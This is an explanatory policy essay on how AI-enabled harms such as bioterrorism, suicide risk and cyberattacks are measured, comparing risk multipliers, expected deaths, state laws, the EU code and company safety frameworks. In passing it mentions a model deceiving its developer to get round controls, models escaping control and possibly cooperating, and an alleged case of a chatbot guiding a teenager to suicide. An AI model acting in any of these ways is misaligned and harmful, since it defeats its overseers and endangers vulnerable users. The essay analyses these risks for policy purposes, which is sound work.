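The figures of 2,000 and 14,000 deaths are medians, so they probably understate expected deaths, because a small chance of an enormous toll raises an average much more than a median. Multiplying a 1.05% chance by 2.5 million deaths gives about 26,000 a year, not 14,000. If the uncertainty follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, as Righetti's ranges roughly suggest, the averages would be near 8,000 without the AI and 58,000 with it. The AI would still multiply expected deaths by about 7, but it would add about 50,000 a year instead of 12,000.

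The reviewers were six specialists and five "superforecasters", people with an excellent record of predicting world events. One of the specialists was Rocco Casagrande, whose firm had assessed gain-of-function research for the US government. Most of the reviewers' medians were close to Righetti's, but they had read a draft of his reasoning before giving their own numbers, so their agreement is weaker support than independent agreement would be. Some individual ranges did not overlap.

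The specialists' answers also show that ratios between medians can mislead. Their median chance of an epidemic tripled, from 0.2% to 0.6%, while their median toll rose only from 5,000 deaths to 7,000. If AI makes epidemics three times as likely and no less deadly, the toll should triple too. But the medians came from separate questions, and the specialist who gave the middle answer to one may not have given the middle answer to the other. A reader who saw only the two tolls would conclude that AI raises the danger by 40%, which may not be what any of the six believed.

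### The forecast of a fivefold increase

A survey of experts gave results of a similar size. The Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters to estimate the chance that people would cause an epidemic killing more than 100,000 in 2028, for *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025). (LLMs, or large language models, are the kind of AI behind chatbots.) The median expert put the chance at 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists on a written test about laboratory problems. This fivefold increase made headlines in July 2025. The generalists gave similar answers.

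The excess risk is 1.2 percentage points a year, and each such epidemic would kill at least 100,000 people, so:

extra expected deaths per year = 0.012 × 100,000 = at least 1,200

The true figure would be higher, because some epidemics would kill far more than the minimum. If the average epidemic killed 2.5 million people, as in Righetti's model, the figure would be 30,000.

Righetti's estimate is not independent of the institute's. He used answers from the same 46 experts and 22 forecasters to choose several of his inputs, although he gave some of those answers little weight. His estimate also includes smaller epidemics than the institute's does, from 10,000 deaths upwards, but only those that lone attackers cause.

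The experts thought that safeguards would remove most of the added risk. If AI enabled half of non-experts to make a flu virus, their median estimate of the annual risk was 1.25%. It fell to 0.4% if AI companies kept their models' inner workings private and prevented users from getting round the safeguards, and if suppliers of genetic material had to screen customers and orders. The fall is measured from 1.25% because the 1.5% estimate is for the scenario with the written test. At 100,000 deaths per epidemic, the safeguards would prevent at least 850 expected deaths a year and cut the multiplier from about 4.2 to about 1.3. The remaining excess risk of 0.1 percentage points would mean at least 100 expected deaths a year.

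AI had already met the condition for the 1.5% estimate when the institute published the study. Most participants had expected that to happen after 2030, but by April 2025 OpenAI's o3 model had matched the top virologists on the test. The institute thought AI had probably also met another of the study's conditions, strong performance on long written questions about biological threats. Taken literally, the experts' forecasts imply that the yearly risk is now 1.5%.

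Later forecasts do not support this. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues describe a second survey, which the institute ran after o3 had matched the virologists. It asked 77 superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists how likely a very similar event was in 2028: a human-caused outbreak that kills at least 100,000 people or does $1 trillion of damage. The median was again 0.3%. The second group was different from the first, and some of its members may have been counting on safeguards or may not have known about the test result. But if forecasters generally thought that passing the test made an epidemic five times as likely, the median should have moved towards 1.5%.

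The second group also disagreed widely. A quarter of them put the risk below 0.005% and another quarter put it above 1%. Suppose one person puts the risk at 0.005% and another at 1%, both accept that AI multiplies it by five, and an outbreak kills 100,000 people. The first should conclude that AI adds 20 expected deaths a year and the second that it adds 4,000, even though they accept the same multiplier.

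### A trial with 153 novices

The written test measured what an AI system knows, while *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) measured whether AI helps people in a laboratory. Between June and August 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, had up to 39 four-hour sessions to work alone on tasks that together resemble making a virus. Half could use the internet, and the other half could also use the leading models of the time from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions.

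Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%), a multiplier of 0.79. Because only nine people succeeded, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI could have cut the success rate by about three-quarters or more than doubled it.

Hong and colleagues combined results from all the tasks in a statistical model, a step they had not planned in advance. They estimated that AI multiplies success at a typical task of this kind by about 1.4 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62) and success at completing the whole core sequence by 1.32 (0.69 to 2.35). They put the chance that AI helps at all with a typical task at about 86%.

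Other results also suggest a modest benefit. In one of the core tasks, growing cells, 69% of people with AI succeeded, compared with 55% of those without it, a difference that just missed statistical significance. Those with AI also finished that task about six days sooner. For 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked across the tasks, more people with AI reached the step than people without it. But on another core task, the AI models often gave wrong details, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

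An AI system that sped up the work could help more would-be attackers succeed before they give up, even if it taught them nothing they could not eventually learn elsewhere. Righetti estimates that only about a third of those who put in a month of work would last three months, and about 8% would last a year.

The difference between the trial's two groups was −1.4 percentage points, and a standard calculation from the counts gives a 95% range of about −10 to +7. A 10-point gain like the one in Righetti's scenario is therefore unlikely on these tasks with mid-2025 models. Those models might still have passed his test, which involves a different virus and allows three months instead of eight weeks. The trial also provides little evidence about the models of late 2026, and researchers do not appear to have published a comparable laboratory trial of those.

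His model can also turn the trial's multiplier into expected deaths. Suppose that AI multiplies laboratory success by the same factor for graduates and other people, and changes neither the PhDs' success nor anyone's willingness to try. These two groups cause about 26% of the baseline risk, so:

multiplier for an epidemic = 0.74 + 0.26 × multiplier for laboratory success

| Multiplier for laboratory success | Where it comes from | Multiplier for an epidemic | Change from 2,000 deaths a year |
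|---|---|---|---|
| 0.69 | Bottom of the trial's range | 0.92 | 160 fewer |
| 1.32 | The trial's central estimate | 1.08 | 170 more |
| 2.35 | Top of the trial's range | 1.35 | 710 more |
| 5 | Hypothetical | 2.05 | 2,100 more |

Even at the top of the trial's range, AI would raise the risk of an epidemic by only about a third. But the calculation depends heavily on who benefits from AI. If it helped PhDs by the same proportion as everyone else, the central estimate would be 640 additional deaths a year instead of 170.

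Forecasters took a similar view of how laboratory skill affects the risk of an epidemic. Parry and colleagues asked them to imagine that the trial was repeated in 2026 and that 25% of people with AI completed the core tasks, compared with 5% of those without it. Their median estimate of the outbreak risk rose from 0.3% to 0.7%, so they expected a fivefold difference in completion rates to roughly double the risk.

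The same forecasters had expected AI to help much more than it did. Before seeing the results, the median forecaster predicted that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group would finish. Virologists made the least accurate predictions, at 30% and 40%. Of the 65 who answered again after learning the results, 26 lowered their estimate of the outbreak risk, 9 raised it and 30 did not change it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. They expected 7% of people with AI to succeed in a repeat of the study in 2026, and 11% in 2030.

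Across the two surveys, forecasters underestimated how soon AI would match experts on a written test and overestimated how much it would help a beginner in a laboratory. The 1.5% estimate was based on the assumption that AI able to match experts on the test would also help beginners considerably in the laboratory. The trial is a reason to doubt that assumption, at least for the models tested, and to think the fivefold increase is too high for mid-2025. But the forecasters underestimated the speed of progress once and could do so again, so their prediction of 11% by 2030 may be too low.

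### Anthropic's uplift ratio

AI companies also run uplift trials, and Anthropic for a time used a ratio to interpret its own. It described one trial in the system card, or safety document, that it published with its Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 models in 2025. Groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. A control group used ordinary internet resources, and the others also used a version of Claude without safeguards. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans.

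The control group scored 25% on average. People with Sonnet 4 scored 42%, a ratio of 1.70, and people with Opus 4 scored 63%, a ratio of 2.53. Anthropic had decided beforehand that a ratio of 2.8 or less would keep the risk acceptable and that a ratio of 5 or more would create significant additional risk. Partly because it thought 2.53 was too close to 2.8, it released Opus 4 with stricter protections, known as ASL-3, as a precaution.

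These ratios compare scores on written plans, so they are not risk multipliers. A plan that scores 63% does not have a 63% chance of working, and every participant made at least one critical error. If every plan would have failed, a score 2.5 times as high might not make an attack any more likely. Anthropic acknowledged that written trials are much weaker evidence than real-world trials, and that it was unsure how uplift in a test translates into uplift in the real world.

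The ratio also depends heavily on the control group's score. Because that score was 25%, even perfect plans would have given a ratio of only 4, so no AI model could have reached the upper threshold of 5. If the control group had scored 20%, which could easily happen by chance with 8 to 10 people, the same plans from the Opus 4 group would have had a ratio of 3.15, above the lower threshold. When the control score changes by a few points, the largest possible difference in scores changes by only the same few points, though the difference is just as uncertain as the ratio. The system card gave an alternative upper threshold, a "raw uplift" of 0.8. If that meant a gain of 80 points, it was also out of reach, because the largest possible gain over the control group was 75 points.

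Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) defines two biological thresholds. A model crosses the lower one, CB-1, if it can significantly help people with basic technical training make and use known kinds of chemical or biological weapon that could cause a catastrophe. It crosses CB-2 if it can replace the rare experts a well-resourced team would otherwise need to develop a new one. Neither definition includes a ratio, a probability or a number of deaths. CB-1 is worded similarly to the 2025 ASL-3 threshold, for which the ratio was only one of several tests.

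Anthropic concedes that it is difficult to be fully confident whether a model has crossed CB-1. It treats Opus 5 as having crossed that threshold, applies ASL-3 protections and describes the remaining catastrophic risk as low but not negligible. It concluded that Opus 5 does not cross CB-2. It may also skip uplift trials for models that are not at the frontier because it considers the results unlikely to change its assessment.

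A definition in words avoids the false precision of a cut-off at 2.8, but outsiders can't easily check whether a company has applied it correctly. "Significantly" could mean a large ratio or a large difference in how many people succeed.

CB-2, the separate threshold for expert-level help, addresses a risk that trials with novices cannot measure. In Righetti's model, doubling the success rate of biology PhDs would add as much risk as nearly quadrupling everyone else's. The model covers lone attackers, while CB-2 concerns well-resourced teams, so it cannot be used to quantify that threshold. But it suggests that a trial showing no benefit to beginners could miss a large increase in risk if the same AI system made a few trained people much more capable.

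## What do AI laws and company safety rules measure?

State laws in the United States define an AI catastrophe by how many people it would hurt or how much property it would destroy. The definitions include no probability, and none of the laws bans a model that could cause such a catastrophe. Companies' own rules mostly depend on what a model can do, but several companies also have rules that compare their models with their rivals', and some of these rules let a company weaken its safeguards because a competitor has weaker ones.

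### More than 50 people in one incident

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on "frontier" models, the most powerful general-purpose AI models, and all three define catastrophic risk the same way. The California statute, reproduced in the policy archive AGORA as *California SB 53* (2025), defines it as "a foreseeable and material risk" that a company's work on such a model will "materially contribute" to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to causing over $1 billion of property damage, in a "single incident".

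The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things. It could give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It could, without meaningful human supervision, carry out a cyberattack or do something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. Or it could escape the control of its developer or user.

The definitions in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) match California's almost word for word. New York's governor signed the original act in December 2025 and an amended version on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, and the law takes effect on January 1, 2027. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains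 that the amendment replaced New York's original definition with California's.

The figure of 50 determines only how severe the harm must be. Deaths and serious injuries count equally, so an incident that seriously injured 51 people would qualify, but one that killed 50 and hurt nobody else would not, unless it also did enough damage. The words "single incident" matter more, because they exclude a model whose bad medical advice killed a thousand people one at a time. The laws therefore cover societal risk but not the ordinary harm count.

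Britain's Health and Safety Executive also used 50 deaths in its proposed limit for industrial accidents, but unlike the American laws, it combined that number with a frequency of 1 in 5,000 a year.

### How likely, and how much of a contribution?

The three state laws use the words "foreseeable" and "material" rather than a frequency, and none of them defines either word. In law, a harm is usually foreseeable if a reasonable person could have anticipated it, and material means significant enough to matter. A company therefore can't escape the definition by pointing out that its models have never killed anyone, but it's unclear how small a chance of harm would still be material.

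Suppose that each year Model X has a one-in-10-million chance of contributing to a pandemic that kills 90 million people, and Model Y has a one-in-1,000 chance of contributing to a gas attack that kills 60. If "material" describes the probability, Y probably qualifies and X probably doesn't. If it describes the expected harm, X is far worse, with 9 expected deaths a year against 0.06. The wording allows either reading, and the company that built the model is the first to choose one.

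The causal test is looser than the one American courts often apply to injuries from chemicals. Suppose a model raises an attacker's chance of success from 20% to 30%. The attributable fraction is a third, so a victim could not show that the model more likely than not made the difference. But a contribution can be material without being decisive, and a third is hard to dismiss as immaterial. Before the amendment, New York's bill set a stricter test. It required the harm to be a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. Read literally, that would exclude most catastrophes worth legislating about, because hardly anyone thinks releasing one model will probably lead to a mass-casualty attack.

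All three laws exclude the risk from information that people can already find in much the same form "from a source other than a foundation model" (the kind of general-purpose AI model behind chatbots). This makes the definition's baseline a world in which people have libraries and search engines but no AI. The exclusion lets a company discount an answer that appears in a textbook, but not one that is otherwise available only from a rival's chatbot.

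The exclusion covers only information, though, and people who worry about AI coaching amateurs in a laboratory mostly worry about help with troubleshooting. A model might help someone work out why his cells keep dying while mentioning only facts that are already in a manual. A court would have to decide whether that help is "substantially similar" to the manual.

### What companies must do about a catastrophic risk

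None of the three laws bans a company from releasing a model that poses a catastrophic risk. Most of the duties fall on "large frontier developers", which have over $500 million in annual revenue and have used more than 10^26 computing operations to train a model. These developers must publish and follow a safety framework that explains how they decide which capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk and what they do about those capabilities. They must also summarise their risk assessments before or when they release a model, and regularly send the state a summary of the risks from models they use internally.

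A company could conclude that its model poses a catastrophic risk, publish that conclusion along with some modest safeguards, and release the model without breaking any of these rules. Lawyers at Akerman compare the Illinois law to American securities law because it requires disclosure and leaves the public, rather than the state, to judge which models are good or bad.

The laws differ mainly in how they check on companies:

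| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Statement a large developer must file to operate | None | Names, addresses, owners and contacts | Similar, from January 2027 |
| Independent audit | None | None | Yearly, from January 2028 |

New York's filing rule is the closest thing to a ban. It bars large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model without a current statement and payment of their share of the regulator's costs. A company could therefore lose its right to operate for failing to file or pay, but not because its model is dangerous. The Illinois audit is also narrow, because the auditor checks whether the company has complied with the law and its own framework, not whether the remaining risk is tolerable.

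New York's fines go up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, at most 0.6% of the revenue of the smallest company in the "large" category. According to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*, only the state attorney general can enforce each of the three laws, so victims cannot sue under them.

One reporting duty applies before anyone gets hurt. A "critical safety incident" includes a model deceiving its developer to get round controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows "materially increased catastrophic risk". This resembles the near-miss reporting that Ritterson and Casagrande proposed for laboratories, and could produce useful counts before anyone has died. But the theft of a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, counts only if it leads to death or injury, so a state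 might never hear about a theft that makes a later attack possible.

### Europe lets companies define an acceptable risk

The European Union's AI Act defines risk by the probability and severity of harm, which is closer to expected harm than the American definition. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) gives companies a voluntary way to show that they comply with the act. Companies that sign it must write down their "systemic risk acceptance criteria", divide each serious risk into tiers, and explain which safeguards each tier would require. They must also estimate when their models will exceed the highest tier any of them has reached.

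Before putting a model on the market, a signatory has to identify and analyse the model's risks and decide whether they are acceptable. If they aren't, it must add safeguards and repeat the assessment. In Commitment 4 of the code, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, signatories also promise to use this assessment to decide whether to go ahead with developing, releasing or using the model. The American laws require less. A company that finds a catastrophic risk only has to disclose it and apply whatever safeguards its framework describes.

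But under the European code, each company also writes its own criteria, so two signatories could reach opposite decisions about identical models while both following their criteria. Britain's nuclear regulator, by contrast, sets the limits itself, and an operator cannot substitute its own.

It is also unclear whether the criteria should apply to total or added risk. The code refers to risks "stemming from the model", but it lists an analysis of what other models on the market can do as an example of useful background research. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in the GovAI policy brief *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, conclude that companies are apparently allowed to compare themselves with openly available models when deciding how well to protect a model from theft. They find it less clear whether companies may make this comparison for the safety of the model's behaviour.

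### What triggers a company's own rules?

Thirteen organisations had published safety frameworks by October 2025. Most of the leading ones relied on capability thresholds, levels of ability at which the company must add safeguards or stop. Anthropic called these levels Capability Thresholds, OpenAI used "High" and "Critical", and Google DeepMind referred to "critical capabilities".

Companies have a practical reason to start from capabilities. They can test before release whether a model can troubleshoot a virology experiment, but they can't test how many people will want to start an epidemic. In Righetti's model of bioterrorism, a capability test helps estimate one of the six quantities, the share of people who could make the virus, and reveals little about the rest. A model could cross the threshold and add very few expected deaths if almost nobody wanted to attack. It could also stay below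 the threshold and add many if it slightly helped a large number of determined people.

Many capability thresholds involve an implicit comparison. Anthropic's lower biological threshold, as defined in its July 2026 system card, depends on whether a model can *significantly* help people with basic training, which in turn depends on how well they would do without it. Amazon's threshold required "material uplift" beyond publicly available research and tools such as internet search. Microsoft also compared its models with existing tools, including open-weight models, which anyone can download.

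Meta's February 2025 framework used added risk itself as the trigger. It listed catastrophic scenarios and treated a model as critical only if the scenario "would not occur without this particular model". This strict test of causation fails when either of two models would be enough to cause the harm. Suppose Meta and a rival each release a model that would let the same group build the same weapon. If either model were withheld, the group could still attack using the other, so neither would count as critical, even though withholding both would prevent the attack. Williams and colleagues could not tell from the framework how Meta applied the test in practice.

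| Framework | What triggers safeguards | How a rival's model could matter |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, May 2025 | Capability | Anthropic might lower its safeguards if a rival crossed the same threshold without equivalent ones |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Capability | OpenAI could lower its safeguards if this did not meaningfully raise the overall risk |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Capability | Google DeepMind might accept weaker security if public models were about as capable and less secure |
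| Meta, February 2025 | Added risk | A model was not critical if the harm would happen without it |

None of the four used total risk as its trigger. OpenAI came closest, by making the overall risk a condition for weakening its safeguards.

### Four comparison cases for marginal risk

Marginal risk is the risk that a model adds to a chosen comparison case:

marginal risk = risk with the new model − risk in the comparison case

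Total risk, which Williams and colleagues call absolute risk, is all the risk of a harm, whatever its source. Marginal risk is a kind of excess risk. The natural comparison for benzene or smoking is with people who avoid it, but a new AI model has several reasonable comparisons, and the choice among them can affect the estimate of marginal risk more than anything about the model.

Suppose the yearly chance of a man-made epidemic will be 0.6% after a company releases its new model, and that an epidemic would kill 2.5 million people on average. The other figures here are also invented:

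| Comparison case | Yearly chance in that case | Marginal risk | Risk multiplier | Added expected deaths per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.10% | 0.50 points | 6 | 12,500 |
| 2023 technology | 0.12% | 0.48 points | 5 | 12,000 |
| The company's previous model | 0.50% | 0.10 points | 1.2 | 2,500 |
| A rival's equally capable model, already public | 0.60% | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The arithmetic is correct in every row, and the total is always 15,000 expected deaths a year. A company could report that its model adds nothing, a campaigner could reply that AI has made an epidemic six times as likely, and both would be telling the truth.

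*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* describes two kinds of baseline for measuring the risk a model adds. One excludes modern AI, which could mean using 2023 technology, and the other includes the most dangerous models already available. The paper reviewed company policies and found that developers did not consistently say which kind they used. Outsiders need to know this to interpret a claim that a model adds little risk.

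Williams and colleagues mention human performance as another comparison. It can show that a model does a task as well as an expert, but this measures the model's ability. Estimating risk from it requires knowing how many would-be attackers have no expert to help them.

### Clauses that depend on rivals

At least six companies (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon) referred explicitly or implicitly to rivals' models in the frameworks that Williams and colleagues examined. Amazon's was the least clear, because its "existing tools" may or may not include other companies' AI.

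Anthropic's clause became broader over time. In 2023 the company envisaged loosening its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe, and only after consulting governments. From October 2024, it might lower its safeguards if another developer had crossed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards and in a way that posed a serious risk to the world. Its reason was that "the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small". If it did lower them, it promised to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act.

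Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company dropped its pledge to pause development when it lacked adequate safeguards, and would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over a competitor. The earlier clause let a rival's conduct affect how strong Anthropic's safeguards had to be, and under the new policy a rival's progress can also affect whether Anthropic pauses development.

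OpenAI added its clause in April 2025, with more conditions. It would have to confirm rigorously that a rival had released or developed a comparably dangerous model without comparable safeguards. It would also have to announce any change, judge that the change "does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm", keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's, and share information to support its claim that they are stronger.

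On its own, the promise to keep safeguards stronger than a rival's would let OpenAI weaken its own considerably. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards stop 99% of dangerous requests and a rival's stop 50%. OpenAI could cut its own to 51% and keep the promise, but 49 times as many dangerous requests would get through. Only the condition that overall risk not meaningfully increase would prevent this, and OpenAI would decide which increases were meaningful.

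Google DeepMind partly moved in the other direction. In February 2025 it said that its adoption of its own protocols might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. It removed that statement in September 2025 but kept the option of weaker security when less secure public models were about as capable. It still said that some measures would do little good unless the whole industry took them.

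New York can fine a large developer for breaking its own framework, but a company that weakens its safeguards under one of these clauses has not broken its framework. A company without such a clause could add one if it published the new version and a justification within 30 days. The law might therefore hold a company to its safeguards only until a competitor abandons its own.

A company might still have trouble reconciling such a clause with the statutory definition. California's exclusion for public information does not cover information people can get only from AI, so an assessment that discounted everything a rival's chatbot could provide might miss risks the law covers. The company could answer that a model doesn't "materially contribute" to an attack that would have happened anyway, though the definition does not clearly settle this.

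### How small increases add up

Suppose a company will release a model only if it adds no more than 20% to the risk left by its last one. The yearly chance of a catastrophe starts at 0.1%, and each release uses the full allowance. After ten releases:

0.1% × 1.2^10 = 0.62%

| Release | Yearly chance | Multiplier against the previous model | Multiplier against no AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.12% | 1.2 | 1.2 |
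| 3 | 0.17% | 1.2 | 1.7 |
| 5 | 0.25% | 1.2 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 0.62% | 1.2 | 6.2 |

Every release passes the company's test, but after ten releases the total risk is 6.2 times as high. Each release also adds more risk than the one before. If a catastrophe would kill 2.5 million people, the first release adds 500 expected deaths a year and the tenth adds about 2,600, although each multiplies the risk by 1.2.

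A fixed comparison case would catch this. If the company allowed itself an increase of up to 50% over a world without AI, it could not make the third release. Tightening the per-release limit would help much less, because the company could release models more often. Twenty releases that each added 9.5% would have about the same effect as ten that each added 20%. Five companies could also produce that effect in a year with two 20% releases each, and each could correctly say that it had raised the risk by only 44%.

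*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines* warns of this outcome, in which every model looks safe when judged by the risk it adds, while the cumulative risk becomes unacceptable. Williams and colleagues compare it to the frog that doesn't notice the water heating up. They add that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has itself warned of "risk creep".

The calculation assumes that every release raises the risk and nothing else lowers it. Better vaccines, stricter screening of DNA orders, or a new model with better safeguards than the one it replaces could offset some of the increase. A fixed baseline also gets harder to measure as AI spreads. A trial can compare AI users with people who have only a search engine, but search engines now give AI answers too, and in a few years it may be hard to tell what an amateur could have done with 2023 technology. Even so, a rough estimate against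 a fixed baseline would be better than a precise one whose baseline resets with each release.

### Does one company's restraint change the total?

Supporters of marginal risk have a good argument about measurement. A company can seldom estimate the total risk of a catastrophe, but some unknowns, such as the number of would-be attackers in Righetti's model, cancel out when risks are compared as a ratio. Williams and colleagues accept this and call marginal risk a sensible approach in general, but they doubt that a competitor's model should be the comparison case.

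Anthropic and OpenAI defended that comparison by arguing that stricter safeguards may achieve little once a rival has released a similar model without them. This is clearly right if a terrorist knows he can download an equally capable model without safeguards, because another company's refusal to help won't stop him. Safeguards also take time and money, and if a careful company loses its customers to a careless one, everyone may be less safe, although none of the frameworks gives competition as a reason.

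A company would first have to show that it was in this situation. It would need to know what its rival's model can do, which companies struggle to establish even for their own models. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections, it was still unsure whether the model had crossed the threshold that required them. The company would also need to know how good its rival's safeguards are, which some companies keep secret for security reasons. Commercial pressure may also make a company too quick to believe that its rival is careless.

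Even with perfect information, the argument works only for some harms. For misuse, Williams and colleagues say it works only if attackers know about the rival's model, can easily switch to it, and gain nothing from using both. They think the last condition is unlikely to hold, because models have different strengths and an attacker might use one for planning and another for writing code.

For accidents, the argument fails almost completely, because the harm depends on how many people use the model. Suppose a safeguard prevents one serious injury a year for every 100,000 users. If a rival with 10 million users drops it, that causes 100 injuries a year. If a company with 200 million users also drops it, that causes another 2,000 a year, just as many as if the rival had kept the safeguard.

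The risk of losing control grows with the number of models. If one model has a 1% chance of escaping its developer's control, a second with the same independent chance raises the probability that at least one escapes to almost 2%. Williams and colleagues add that escaped models might work together, so the combined danger could be greater still.

Other industries rarely judge safety against the worst competitor, which would let that competitor set the standard for everyone. An airline could not persuade a regulator to let it cut maintenance because another airline had more crashes. European transport regulators use a French principle called GAMAB, which requires a new system to be at least as safe overall as the best existing practice, so the standard cannot fall. AI companies have a partial precedent in biology, where officials sometimes treat one more laboratory working on a familiar virus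 as adding little risk, but those laboratories work under strict regulation.

Some critics reject marginal risk as a justification for dangerous work. They argue that endangering strangers is not excused by the fact that other people are endangering them too. A drunk driver, for example, cannot defend himself by pointing out that many other drivers on the road were drunk. Courts sometimes apply the same principle in tort cases. Williams and colleagues describe a worker exposed to asbestos at five mines, when exposure at any two would have been enough to cause his cancer. Each mine's owner could say that the worker would have fallen ill anyway, but some courts would hold all five liable.

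Arithmetic gives the critics further support. Suppose ten companies each have an independent chance of causing a catastrophe:

| Each company's chance | Total for ten companies | Added by the tenth company |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.6% | 0.9 points |
| 10% | 65% | 3.9 points |
| 50% | 99.9% | 0.1 points |

In the last row, each company is 50 times as dangerous as in the first. Yet the tenth company adds less risk than it does in the first row, because the other nine already make a catastrophe almost certain. A rule that allowed any company to proceed if it added less than half a percentage point of risk would stop the tenth company in the first row but allow it to proceed in the last.

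The figure of 0.1 points is still correct for one company stopping if nobody followed its example, so the company is right that its restraint alone would change very little. A government that could stop all ten would remove 99.9 points. The government would be wrong to use the company's figure, because that figure applies to a decision about one model and the government is deciding on a rule for everyone.

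## Which rule should decide whether an AI capability is banned?

A two-stage rule handles the cases below best. Regulators would use the risk multiplier to choose which AI capabilities to study, then weigh the harm each might do against the benefits lost under a ban and the protection safeguards could give. But this rule can overlook a product that adds a small risk for each of millions of users. It also relies so heavily on judgement that its results depend greatly on who applies it.

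### Four candidate rules

The limits in these rules are invented, but any real rule would need some.

1. The multiplier rule bans a capability that makes a given harm more than 5 times as likely.
2. The expected-deaths rule bans a capability that adds more than 1,000 expected deaths a year.
3. The catastrophe rule bans a capability that adds more than 0.2 percentage points to the yearly chance of a catastrophe, whatever the multiplier. A catastrophe is a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion of damage, as in the American state laws.
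4. Under the two-stage rule, regulators study any capability whose multiplier might exceed 1.25. They ban it if the upper range of its excess harm, with the best available safeguards, outweighs the benefits lost.

If the catastrophe rule instead limited the total probability, it could ban a model that made no difference to that probability. The experts surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute put the yearly chance of a large man-made epidemic at 0.3% without the AI capability they were asked about, which would already exceed a limit of 0.2%.

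### Three cases

In Righetti's biological weapons scenario, AI coaches amateurs, which raises the yearly chance of an epidemic from 0.15% to 1.05% and adds 12,000 deaths a year.

The second case is a chatbot used by people at risk of suicide. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with "explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent", according to the Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress*. ChatGPT had roughly 800 million weekly users, so that is about 1.2 million people a week. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* notes that OpenAI called its estimates rough.

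These are people at risk who use a chatbot, and the figures don't measure how many of them it has harmed. One family alleges that ChatGPT guided a teenager to take his own life, but a single allegation isn't enough to estimate how much a chatbot changes the risk of suicide. Suppose that 5 million people have such conversations over a year, and that 1 in 200 of them would die by suicide without the chatbot. If the chatbot multiplies that risk by 1.05, it adds 1,250 deaths. If it multiplies the risk by 0.95, because it persuades some people to seek help, it prevents 1,250 deaths. The usage figures are compatible with either multiplier.

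The third case is GPT-6 Astra, an AI model that OpenAI released in September 2026. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that the model had reached the company's "Critical" threshold for cyber capability. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. This describes the model's abilities, not how much damage it would cause. Suppose the yearly chance of a cyberattack doing over $1 billion of damage is 20%, unrestricted access to Astra would raise it to 30%, and such an attack costs $2 billion on average. The expected added damage would be $200 million a year, equivalent to about 22 deaths valued at $9.1 million each.

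| | Biological weapons | Chatbot and suicide | Cyberattacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the figures | Righetti's scenario | Mostly invented | Invented |
| Risk multiplier | 7 | 1.05 | 1.5 |
| Added expected deaths per year | 12,000 | 1,250 | Equivalent to 22 |
| Added yearly chance of a catastrophe | 0.9 points | None | 10 points |
| Multiplier rule | Ban | Allow | Allow |
| Expected-deaths rule | Ban | Ban | Allow |
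| Catastrophe rule | Ban | Allow | Ban |
| Two-stage rule | Study | Overlook | Study |

Only the biological capability would be banned under all of the first three rules. The catastrophe rule would allow the chatbot because suicides happen one at a time, and the expected-deaths rule would allow the cyber capability because its harm is mostly financial. The multiplier rule is not the only rule requiring a ban in any of these cases, but it would be for Activity A, which makes a danger ten times as likely and harms fewer than one person a year.

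The two-stage rule overlooks the chatbot because a multiplier of 1.05 is too small to attract attention. But the people in this example have such a high baseline risk that each 0.01 increase in the multiplier adds 250 deaths a year. Regulators should therefore also study any capability that reaches a very large number of people at high risk, even if its multiplier looks small or nobody has measured it.

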